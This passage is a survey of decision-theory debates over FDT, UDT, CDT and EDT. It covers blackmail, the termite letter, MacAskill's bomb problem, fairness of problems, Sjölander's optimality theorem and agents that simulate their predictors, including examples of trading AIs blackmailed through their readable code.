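An updateful agent that has received the threat assigns probability one to having been threatened. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, however accurate the blackmailer's predictions are. CDT and EDT agents therefore both pay, so a blackmailer who knows how they reason can threaten them and expect to be paid.

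Suppose a blackmailer predicts with 99% accuracy whether an agent would pay, and threatens only those she expects to pay. Of 1,000 agents who would pay, she threatens about 990, who lose $100 each, or $99,000 in total. Of 1,000 agents who would refuse, she threatens about ten, who lose $1,000 each, or $10,000 in total. But each of those ten would have saved $900 by paying.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that agents who refuse to pay choose badly. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar choice again. He says refusing would be "insane" because it is too late to avoid being threatened. Schwarz accepts that refusers receive fewer threats, but he would rather judge a theory by how well it does in many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral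 premises.

His example is less of a problem for updateless agents than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds 99.9999%. An updateless agent would also pay the dollar if the blackmailer were less accurate than that.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "mechanical" version, which avoids the question of whether the blackmailer would carry out a threat that also harms her. She has a program that will publish information incriminating both her and her victim, at a cost of $1,000,000 each. Once she runs it, even she can't stop it, and only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours will. Suppose that she always threatens payers and threatens 0.09% of refusers by mistake. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent refuses, even with the demand in its hand and knowing that she has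 made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (They print 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

### When refusing is the worse policy

Some blackmailers threaten everyone and expose anybody who doesn't pay. Refusing does nothing to deter them, so it costs $1,000 every time, compared with $100 for paying. Suppose that a share *s* of blackmailers behave like this, that the rest predict with 99% accuracy, and that the victim can't tell which kind he has met:

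**Pay: s × $100 + (1 − s) × $99**

**Refuse: s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $10**

Refusing is the better policy only if *s* is below about 9%. If the victim can tell the blackmailers apart, he can pay those who threaten everyone and refuse those who predict his response. But a blackmailer who foresees this policy has a reason to commit to threatening him regardless, before she considers how he would respond.

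How common such blackmailers are will depend partly on what they lose when a victim refuses, because a blackmailer who loses nothing has no reason to predict anyone. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says only that these theories resist "simple forms of blackmail".

Schwarz suggests another way to deter blackmailers: changing what the agent wants. In the first example, a proud CDT agent might value making the blackmailer suffer too at more than $900. It would then refuse to pay by CDT's own standard, and a blackmailer who predicts accurately would leave it alone. This approach doesn't require an account of what depends logically on a choice, which nobody has yet supplied. However, the proud agent would also refuse blackmailers who predict badly or threaten everyone, and would then lose more money than an updateless agent that paid.

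### The termite letter

An EDT agent will even pay a predictor who threatens nothing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a case now usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but truthful predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. In the letter he explains this rule and asks for the money. Suppose he never makes a mistake, and the house has a 1% chance of having termites.

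| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving a letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving a letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Her policy affects whether she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites, so a policy of paying costs her an extra $990 on average and gains her nothing.

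Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a way that makes it easy to see why they disagree here. Let *K* stand for the facts that the act does not causally influence, in this case whether the house has termites. Leaving out a term for the act's further effects, which doesn't matter here, the value of an act *A* is:

**EDT: Σ_K Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)**

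**CDT: Σ_K Pr(K) × u(K, A)**

After the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, the house can't have termites, and if it refuses, the house must have them. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so the agent pays. A CDT agent uses the same probability of termites, *q*, whether it pays or refuses. Refusing is worth −$1,000,000*q* and paying is worth $1,000 less, so the agent refuses.

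Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT's formula looks just like CDT's, except that *K* contains only facts that the output of the agent's decision procedure does not influence. In Newcomb's problem, this removes the contents of the opaque box from *K*, so the agent takes one box. Whether there are termites is still part of *K*, so an FDT agent refuses to pay, as a CDT agent does.

The two agents would still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the CDT agent thinks the letter would have come anyway and the house would still have had termites, which means that a predictor known never to err would have erred. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would not have sent the letter.

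Before any letter arrives, even an EDT agent would choose to bind itself to refuse. Its policy is not then evidence about whether it has termites, so it expects a policy of paying to cost it $990 on average. It changes its mind only when it has the letter and treats the letter's arrival as settled.

The refined versions of EDT that escape the smoking lesion problem still pay the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. It also pays if it is already nearly certain that it will, because refusing would still be terrible news.

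In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the victim is an AI that trades shares. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs the AI $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter counts against EDT, but prefer a case without an unusual predictor. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, John. They show him two lights, one after the other, and erase his memory in between. Each light is red with 90% probability if they are going to torture him, and green with 90% probability if they are not. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well, and he knows he will decide the same way each time.

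If John doesn't pay, a red light means he has a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light might be a rigged one that followed a green one, so he can be less pessimistic. EDT therefore advises him to pay, although paying only makes the light less informative.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument depends on a disputed question about belief after memory loss. If John reasons as halfers do in the Sleeping Beauty problem, paying does not make him more optimistic. This is consistent with the absent-minded driver's case, where EDT gave the best plan when the driver was a halfer. The termite letter does not depend on this dispute, so it may be the clearer objection for anyone willing to accept the predictor.

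### An AI whose code someone can read

A CDT agent refuses to pay in the letter case, but it gives in when a blackmailer makes a real threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem, a researcher obtains the trading AI's source code and can use it to predict the AI's behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

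Once the virus is out, an updateful AI pays the $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If the code showed that the AI would refuse, he would not release the virus and the AI would lose nothing. Even a risk-neutral researcher would release it only if he thought the AI was more than 60% likely to pay, since he gains $100 million if it pays and loses $150 million if it refuses.

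Before anyone steals its code, the same AI would pay to bind itself to refuse. If it sees a 1% chance of such a theft, being ready to pay the researcher costs it $1 million on average, so it should accept any lower price for the commitment. The commitment would change the code that the researcher steals, which would cause him to predict a refusal. Once the virus is out, however, refusing would cost the AI $50 million more than paying, so it would no longer want to bind itself.

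### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An AI that can rewrite its own code can commit itself to a course of action without anyone else's help, so its designers might hope that it would also correct any faults in its decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would correct only some of them.

Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent sees that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, its copy will cooperate too, so it rewrites itself and gets 2 instead of 1.

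If the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, it reasons that the change would affect just one of the players. It therefore doesn't rewrite itself, its copy does the same, and both get 1.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will therefore become what Stastny calls Son of CDT. It keeps the commitments its earlier self would have wanted if a predictor examines it after the rewrite, but acts like an ordinary CDT agent if the predictor learned about it before the rewrite.

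Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this weakness with "retro blackmail". The researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI knows this and has one chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the AI will take it.

A CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself now can't affect what the researcher concludes from its old code. If the researcher expects it to refuse, there will be no virus and the rewrite will make no difference. If the researcher expects it to pay, the virus will come, and an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore leaves its code unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain the virus was coming would even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

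They want a decision theory that would instead reason that the old code will reach the same conclusion about rewriting as the agent does now, so if the agent binds itself to refuse, the researcher will predict this and not release the virus.

The researcher makes the forecast after the AI has had a chance to rewrite itself, but he uses code that he copied before then. That puts the forecast beyond a CDT agent's influence, so anyone who kept the original code could go on exploiting the agent however often it rewrote itself. Choosing policies doesn't solve this on its own. An updateless CDT agent refuses in ordinary counterfactual blackmail but pays in retro blackmail, because its choice of policy can't physically affect the old code. Designers therefore can't rely on an AI that starts with CDT to adopt a better theory. Soares and Fallenstein think that EDT has a similar problem.

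### Does choosing a policy ever do worse?

Soares and Fallenstein claim that an agent that follows the best policy does better whenever that policy calls for a different act from the one that looks best after updating. The acts an updateful agent would choose, one for each observation, themselves make up a policy. An agent that compares all policies can choose that one if it is the best, so it can't do worse than the updateful agent. The updateful agent can't choose freely among policies, because it will pay once it has received a threat.

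This is almost true by definition if "better" means a higher expected value according to the prior. The agent can still do worse in some situations, as the ten refusers who received threats did. The prior also has to be reasonably accurate. In the opening example, a man who thinks the blackmailer is 99% accurate will adopt a policy of refusing. If she is only 80% accurate, his policy will cost him $120 more on average than paying would. An updateful victim doesn't need to know how accurate she is.

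The agent also has to judge correctly what depends on its policy, which updateless CDT fails to do in retro blackmail. The outcome must also depend on what the agent would do, not on how it decides. For example, if someone gives money only to agents that update, an updateless agent can't get any by acting as they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call that problem unfair. They claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. But they haven't managed to define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone punishes anybody who acts in the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. This punishes an act, but that FDT agent can never escape it, while CDT and EDT agents sometimes can.

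In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz challenges the idea of fairness with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can again take an opaque box, or that box and a clear one containing $1,000, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. If they do, and the demon is right, those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz doesn't see why this is any less fair than the original, in which the predictor rewards the opposite disposition.

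Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Arbital's broader definition, meant for updateless theories, counts a problem as fair if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input at all, so Newcomb's Revenge seems to qualify. An updateless agent could deal with it by choosing one policy for both Newcomb's Revenge and the original Newcomb's problem. If the agent expects to face one of the two, and both predictors are perfect, it should take one box in the original only if it thinks its chance of facing the original is above about 50.03%.

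A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the two problems are not equally common. People often decide how far to trust others by predicting their behaviour, but they rarely punish someone for being trustworthy. Schwarz agreed that situations like Newcomb's problem might be common if people cared only about things like money or time in prison. But he pointed out that people also care about each other, their reputations and doing the right thing, which may be enough to make them cooperate without a new decision theory.

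Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, whereas a CDT agent in his position would stay childless and be happier. Having children may be the better policy from a prior that leaves open whether he will exist, but he already exists when he makes the choice.

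## The bomb problem: is it rational to follow the best policy?

In the cases so far, unlucky agents who followed the best policy mostly lost money. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which the agent would die by following it.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs him $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated him to find out which box he would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that he would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She explains in a note that she predicted he would take the right box. He has a happy life ahead of him, and nobody will ever predict him again.

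Suppose that she predicted what he would do if he saw the bomb, and that he would take the left box if he found it empty. Let *L* be the dollar value he puts on not burning to death.

| On seeing the bomb, he would | If she predicts correctly | If she makes a mistake | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death | 10⁻²⁴ × *L* |
| Take the right box | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing | Just under $100 |

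Taking the left box is the better policy when:

**10⁻²⁴ × L < (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100**

This holds if *L* is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. The predictor could also be much less accurate. If the man values his life at $10 million, the left box is the better policy as long as she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

Once he has seen the bomb, however, he knows that taking the left box will kill him and taking the right will cost him $100, so CDT and EDT agents take the right. An FDT agent takes the left because it imagines its decision procedure returning "left" in the simulation too, which would have left the box empty. Of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one burns to death and the others save $100 each, but this man can already see that he would be the one who burns.

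### What the simulated man sees

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated man sees a bomb, and a reader pointed out in a comment on his essay that this matters. If the simulated man sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left holds a bomb. This policy costs $100 only when the predictor errs, so an updateless agent that sees the bomb takes the right box, pays $100 and lives. The case is a problem for updateless agents only if the predictor forecasts what they would do on seeing a bomb.

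If the simulated man sees a bomb, the real one can't be sure which of them he is. A man who would take the left box should even conclude that he is almost certainly the simulation, since the simulation always contains a bomb and his real left box almost never does. In a similar reply to Schwarz about blackmail, a defender of FDT suggested that a victim who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

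The reader who raised the ambiguity thinks a selfish man would reasonably take the right box. If he is simulated, his choice makes no difference to him, and if he is real, the left box kills him. UDT can't accommodate this reasoning because it can't express this kind of selfish preference. Another reader objected that even a selfish man would want to bind himself to the left box before opening his eyes. The first reader agreed, but had no answer for a man who says he never did.

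A further comment suggests that anyone who found the bomb would more probably be misinformed about the predictor. Let *q* be the prior probability that the bomb is there whatever he would do. A policy of taking the left box costs about *q* × *L*, so if *L* is $10 million, that policy is better only if *q* is below about one in 100,000. Few people should be that confident in a stranger's note, so in any realistic version, an updateless man would take the right box too. MacAskill rules out such doubts by assumption, which is a legitimate way to test a theory, but people's horror at the left box may partly reflect doubts they can't set aside.

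### A good disposition and a bad act

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain of the state of the world and of each option's outcome should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. To those who say nobody should be completely certain of anything, he replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

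Guaranteed Payoffs rules out taking the left box, but it also rules out paying in the hitchhiker case and in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. The hitchhiker in town and the agent after the coin toss both know that paying will cost them $100 and gain them nothing. The bomb therefore vividly illustrates how badly updateless choice can turn out, but it does not give an independent reason to reject updateless choice. Someone who is confident that the hitchhiker should pay has to give up the principle or find a relevant difference between the hitchhiker and the bomb.

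MacAskill thinks the argument for FDT confuses a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, the procedure that gives an agent the most utility over its life may sometimes produce the wrong act. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure is best, and then calling an act right if it follows from that procedure. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare all three as rivals.

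MacAskill's alternative, which he calls Global CDT, applies CDT's standard to everything an agent might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. An agent who expected to meet the predictor might do well to become someone who takes the left box. If the agent later took it, MacAskill would call this an irrational act produced by a rational disposition.

Schwarz says decision theorists commonly accept that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. He accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT. He still thinks the acts it recommends are wrong, and he would rather get the same benefits by building a CDT agent that cares about others. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A twin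 who cares equally about both sentences counts the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Staying silent is then never worse than confessing, and it is much better if her twin also stays silent.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies, which leaves no fixed standard for judging decision theories. The objection is reasonable when comparing theories, but it matters less to someone who only wants to build an agent that does well. Schwarz's agent would cooperate with its twin. In the bomb problem, it would have nobody left to care about, so it would pay the $100 and survive.

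### Judging theories by how their followers fare

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world the daughter lives in and on what the parent knows. If the parent knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, the parent might hope that she followed CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, the parent would want her to follow anything else. MacAskill thinks the best procedure in practice would be a messy collection of rules of thumb that resembled none of the three theories.

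Demski makes the claim more precise: UDT gets the most utility as calculated from the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill had objected that, by this standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado would choose an avocado sandwich even after discovering that she preferred hummus. But Demski points out that the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so an updateless agent would take the hummus. As in the barometer case, nobody predicts the choice, and the best policy leads to the same choice as updating.

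Demski compares the man facing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Losing gives the gambler no reason to call the bet irrational. The comparison explains why the policy was good, but the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the man can still pay $100 and live. A gambler who has lost but could leave without paying would be a closer comparison. Philosophers disagree about whether that gambler should pay, for the same reason they disagree about the bomb.

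Demski holds that a well-specified decision problem must include some account of how agents come to face it. The man's choice between burning and paying $100 is therefore a different problem if no predictor put him in that position. CDT and EDT agents treat the two situations as the same, because the predictor's past actions no longer affect the consequences of either act.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their agent is deluded about what it can control. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet it chooses by imagining that it performs others. An FDT agent similarly imagines that a function with only one possible output returns another. They conclude that control is equally problematic for both theories. But a CDT agent can imagine a different act without denying anything it has seen, whereas the FDT agent has to imagine that the bomb in front of it isn't there.

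### Cases where CDT agents fare badly

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that EDT and CDT each face counterexamples that FDT solves. In the case that gives the paper its title, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death has perfectly predicted where he will be. The man can stay or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000.

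In Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, an FDT agent accepts that it will die in either city, so it stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent prefers whichever city it expects not to choose. On one version of CDT, it settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, where both cities look equally good. Someone then offers it, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would raise its chance of survival from zero to one half. The CDT agent declines because it evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its choice, and so acts as if it already had an even chance of surviving.

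This is a serious objection to CDT, because it shows the agent choosing poorly by its own present beliefs and does not rely on an earlier disposition. But it supports only FDT's view of what depends on a choice. An agent that shared this view but updated on what it saw would buy the coin, and would still take the right box on seeing the bomb.

Schwarz thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise. Years after his post, a reader described a plane flown by three identical autopilots that vote on what to do. Schwarz adapted the example to three human pilots who reason from the same data. A pilot's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something is wrong and that the plane should divert. It therefore seems that pilots who follow CDT would all vote to divert, and the plane would never reach its destination. Schwarz admitted that this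 was perplexing and that such a problem would be relatively easy to set up.

### Calling it commitment

The July 2026 proposal to recast FDT as a theory of commitment accepts much of what the critics say. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study when people should bind their future selves to irrational choices. A person could commit today to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, like the agent Stastny calls Son of X. That person would then take the left box out of loyalty to their past self, much as a resolute agent carries out its plan, without having to claim that burning to death was rational.

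This proposal is close to MacAskill's view of dispositions, but it turns them into a single rule. The rule works only if committing to it affects the prediction. The proposal's answer is that nobody has modelled people's uncommitted selves closely enough for this limitation to matter. In MacAskill's story, though, the predictor might have simulated the man as he was before he committed. If so, keeping the commitment would kill him, even though committing had not made an empty box any more likely.

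It is also unclear what would stop the man from taking the right box. If he values loyalty to his past self more than his life, even a CDT agent with his values would take the left box. If he doesn't, he needs another reason to keep the commitment, and whether he has one is still in dispute.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) uses a similar boundary to dismiss FDT. It argues that a decision theory should identify sensible decisions, and that which dispositions to have and how to program an AI are separate questions. One commenter replied that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory". The reply has some force, because defining decision theory as the study of single acts doesn't help a person decide whether to follow a policy or abandon it. FDT still has defenders who accept its answer to the bomb problem, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion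 About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) attributes much of the criticism to misunderstanding.

### What would the theory recommend?

Scoring FDT requires working out what its followers would do, and MacAskill doubts that this is possible in general. If a predictor knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, as it might with Neal's predictor. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this, in which case FDT would lose most of the appeal it gets from one-boxing.

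He also imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical cause, like the smoking lesion, gradually becomes more like a person making a prediction. At some point, an FDT agent would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one because of a tiny physical change.

It is also not always clear whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each answer, but if people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators do the same sums. MacAskill sees no further fact that would settle the matter, so whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's machine.

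Schwarz also sees a difficulty in asking what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. When mathematicians make a false supposition in a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they could conclude that the opaque box was empty, that it held $1 million and that it held a round square.

Demski agrees that lacking an account of such suppositions is a grave problem. He would happily treat some of MacAskill's cases as requirements for a future account, and he isn't sure that an agent should take one box when the predictor's method is so crude. If a fairy tale popular in Scotland influenced a tenth of Scots, for example, a Scot's choice might be logically linked to theirs, but perhaps too weakly to change the forecast. He also argues that CDT and EDT face the same problem once the agent is a computer program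 that can prove things about its own behaviour. The bomb problem avoids part of the difficulty, because MacAskill specifies that the predictor simulated the man.

### Fair problems

A predictor can make any decision theory look good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes the opposite case, in which powerful "mind police" destroy any agent they judge to be using a given theory, whatever act the theory recommends. Since someone could design such a case against any theory, no theory can do best in every possible problem.

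This is why Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the contest to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition, but the mind police do not, because they punish a way of reasoning. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced an early version of Levinstein and Soares's work, claims that FDT outperforms every earlier theory in each case the paper considers.

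According to Schwarz, the definition of fairness hides the original disagreement. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on both the agent's behaviour and the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. MacAskill makes a similar point about utility. Each side already thinks its own act has the highest expected utility, so counting wins in the classic cases assumes that one side is right.

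Whether the bomb problem is fair depends on the definition. Arbital's standard of fairness for updateful theories is narrower than its standard for updateless ones, and allows the payoff to depend only on the agent's response to the input it actually receives. Suppose that the man would take the left box even if he saw a bomb in it and, as almost always happens, he finds it empty. The box is empty because of what he would have done on seeing a bomb, which he never sees. The problem is therefore fair by the broader standard but not by the narrower one. Supporters of UDT can't dismiss the case of the man who burns by calling the problem unfair. They have to argue that the money the others save justifies one such death in a trillion trillion.

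### An optimality theorem and its exception

Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute complains that decision theorists often declare winners without defining how they keep score. As an example, he cites Levinstein and Soares's assertion that EDT gets certain cases right and CDT gets them wrong. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a score from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility that people would then get:

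**Score of theory d = E(U(d))**

He represents the world as a set of equations, each determining one variable from its causes and a random term. An agent, written ε, is one complete set of values for the random terms. Let *A* be the act and *U*(*a*) the utility an agent would get if an outside intervention set its act to *a*. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility of agents who perform that act. A CDT agent chooses the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if all agents were made to perform it.

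Sjölander adds personal decision theory (PDT), whose followers maximise their own expected utility under each act instead of the population's average:

**Choose the a that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε)**

Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. If everyone correctly followed Sjölander's version of CDT, they would all smoke, including the 40% for whom smoking is the worse choice. If they correctly followed PDT instead, each person would do what was best for her.

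Sjölander proves that no theory can score higher than PDT, given two assumptions. Agents must have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and the theory must affect utility only through the act. Writing *U*(*a*, *d*) for the utility of an agent that follows theory *d* and performs act *a*, the latter assumption is:

**U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and theory d**

A PDT agent with a correct model performs whichever act is best for it. If a theory can make a difference only by changing the act, no theory can do better for that agent. Since this is true of every agent, no theory can produce a higher average either.

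The assumption about correct models is very demanding for PDT, because the agent has to know exactly what it would get from each act. The theorem therefore resembles Guaranteed Payoffs applied to a whole population. It applies to people who know what is in the boxes, as the man facing the bomb does, as long as their theory did not help determine the contents.

Predictors can violate this condition, as Sjölander explains in his analysis of Newcomb's problem. If a predictor can detect which theory the agent follows, perhaps from its eye movements or brain activity, the theory affects the forecast and hence the money, whatever the agent then does. The theorem no longer applies, and PDT may lose. CDT and PDT agents both take two boxes, while EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if the policy-maker chooses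 CDT instead of EDT. With $1,000 in the small box and $1,000,000 at stake in the other:

**Score of CDT − score of EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000**

CDT and PDT score higher than EDT only if Δ is below 0.1%. If the predictor remained 99% accurate under either theory, Δ would be 98% and EDT would be $979,000 ahead. If the predictor relied only on traits such as age and sex, which the policy-maker's choice would not change, Δ would be zero and CDT would be $1,000 ahead.

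Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has no observation between the forecast and the act, so it would need an extra arrow to represent the bomb. The same assumption would still fail, because the left box is almost always safe for people who would take it on seeing a bomb and almost always deadly for people who would not. If the policy-maker could choose everyone's theory before the predictor ran her simulations, each person would lose 10⁻²⁴ × *L* on average under FDT and almost $100 under CDT. If he chose after she had placed the bombs, his choice could not affect them, and he would want everyone who saw a bomb to follow CDT. The man in MacAskill's story also chooses after the predictor has placed the bomb, but an updateless agent in his position follows the policy that was best before she placed it.

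## An agent that can simulate its predictor

The man facing the bomb learned what his predictor had done by looking into a box, but an agent with enough computing power could learn this by simulating the predictor's reasoning. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can do this. Writers on UDT call it "agent simulates predictor".

The boxes hold the usual sums, and the one that may hold the larger sum is opaque. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, so it reasons from an outline of how the agent makes decisions and from how much computing power the agent has. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor in full before choosing.

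As in the mugging, the agent's choice depends on how strongly its mathematical intuition module links the forecast to that choice. With these sums, it takes one box if doing so raises the probability of a one-boxing forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points. An agent that ran no simulation and trusted a 99% accurate predictor would put the difference at 98 points and take one box. An agent that has run the simulation knows the forecast, so the difference is zero and it takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument without running a simulation. It foresees two-boxing and leaves the large box empty, and the agent's simulation correctly shows the predictor doing this.

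The agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the simulation would take one box, and a predictor that knew this would give it $1,000,000. The extra computing power therefore leaves the agent $999,000 worse off.

In the transparent-box problem, an updateless agent sees the million and still leaves the small box, because it does not condition on what it sees. An agent that simulates its predictor learns the forecast through its own calculations. The forecast is not part of the input string, so the agent's policy has no entry for it. The agent can therefore lose money by learning the forecast, even if it ignores everything it observes.

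### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that is precise enough to test on such cases. The agent has descriptions of its environment and its own program, and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy would lead to that outcome. If it finds one, it adopts that policy. Otherwise, it moves on to the next outcome.

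In retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts the AI from its old code, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. There is a proof that a policy of refusing leads to losing nothing, because the program the researcher has would also refuse. There is no such proof for a policy of paying, because the researcher would release the virus. The agent therefore refuses, whereas an updateless CDT agent pays.

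Searching for proofs has drawbacks. The agent would need to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine, and the method has no procedure for outcomes that depend on chance. The method can also go wrong when it evaluates another program. If a program provably never chooses a policy, one can prove that choosing it would lead to the best outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction. Given a program that always outputs "Low", the method may name "Med" as the best policy only because the program never outputs it. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent applying the method to itself avoids this problem. If it proved that it would not choose a policy, it would then choose that policy, so it would have proved something false from its axioms.

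Whether the agent takes one box can depend on whether its axioms or the predictor's are stronger. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and proves that Peano arithmetic never proves a falsehood about numbers. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and the agent searches in ZFC. The agent can then prove that the prediction will match its choice. It proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and finds no proof that another choice yields more, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

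If the axioms are exchanged, the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to some fixed length, and the agent can search every proof in Peano arithmetic, however long. The agent can check the predictor's finite search, so it can prove what the large box contains. But it can't prove that ZFC is free of error, so it has no proof that the prediction will match its choice. If the large box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the large box is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. Vladimir Slepnev published a similar model in 2011.

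One could defend the agent by arguing that its axioms give it no reason to trust the predictor's axioms. But the agent also proves that taking one box would yield nothing, even though an agent that predictably took one box would have received the million.

### The number game

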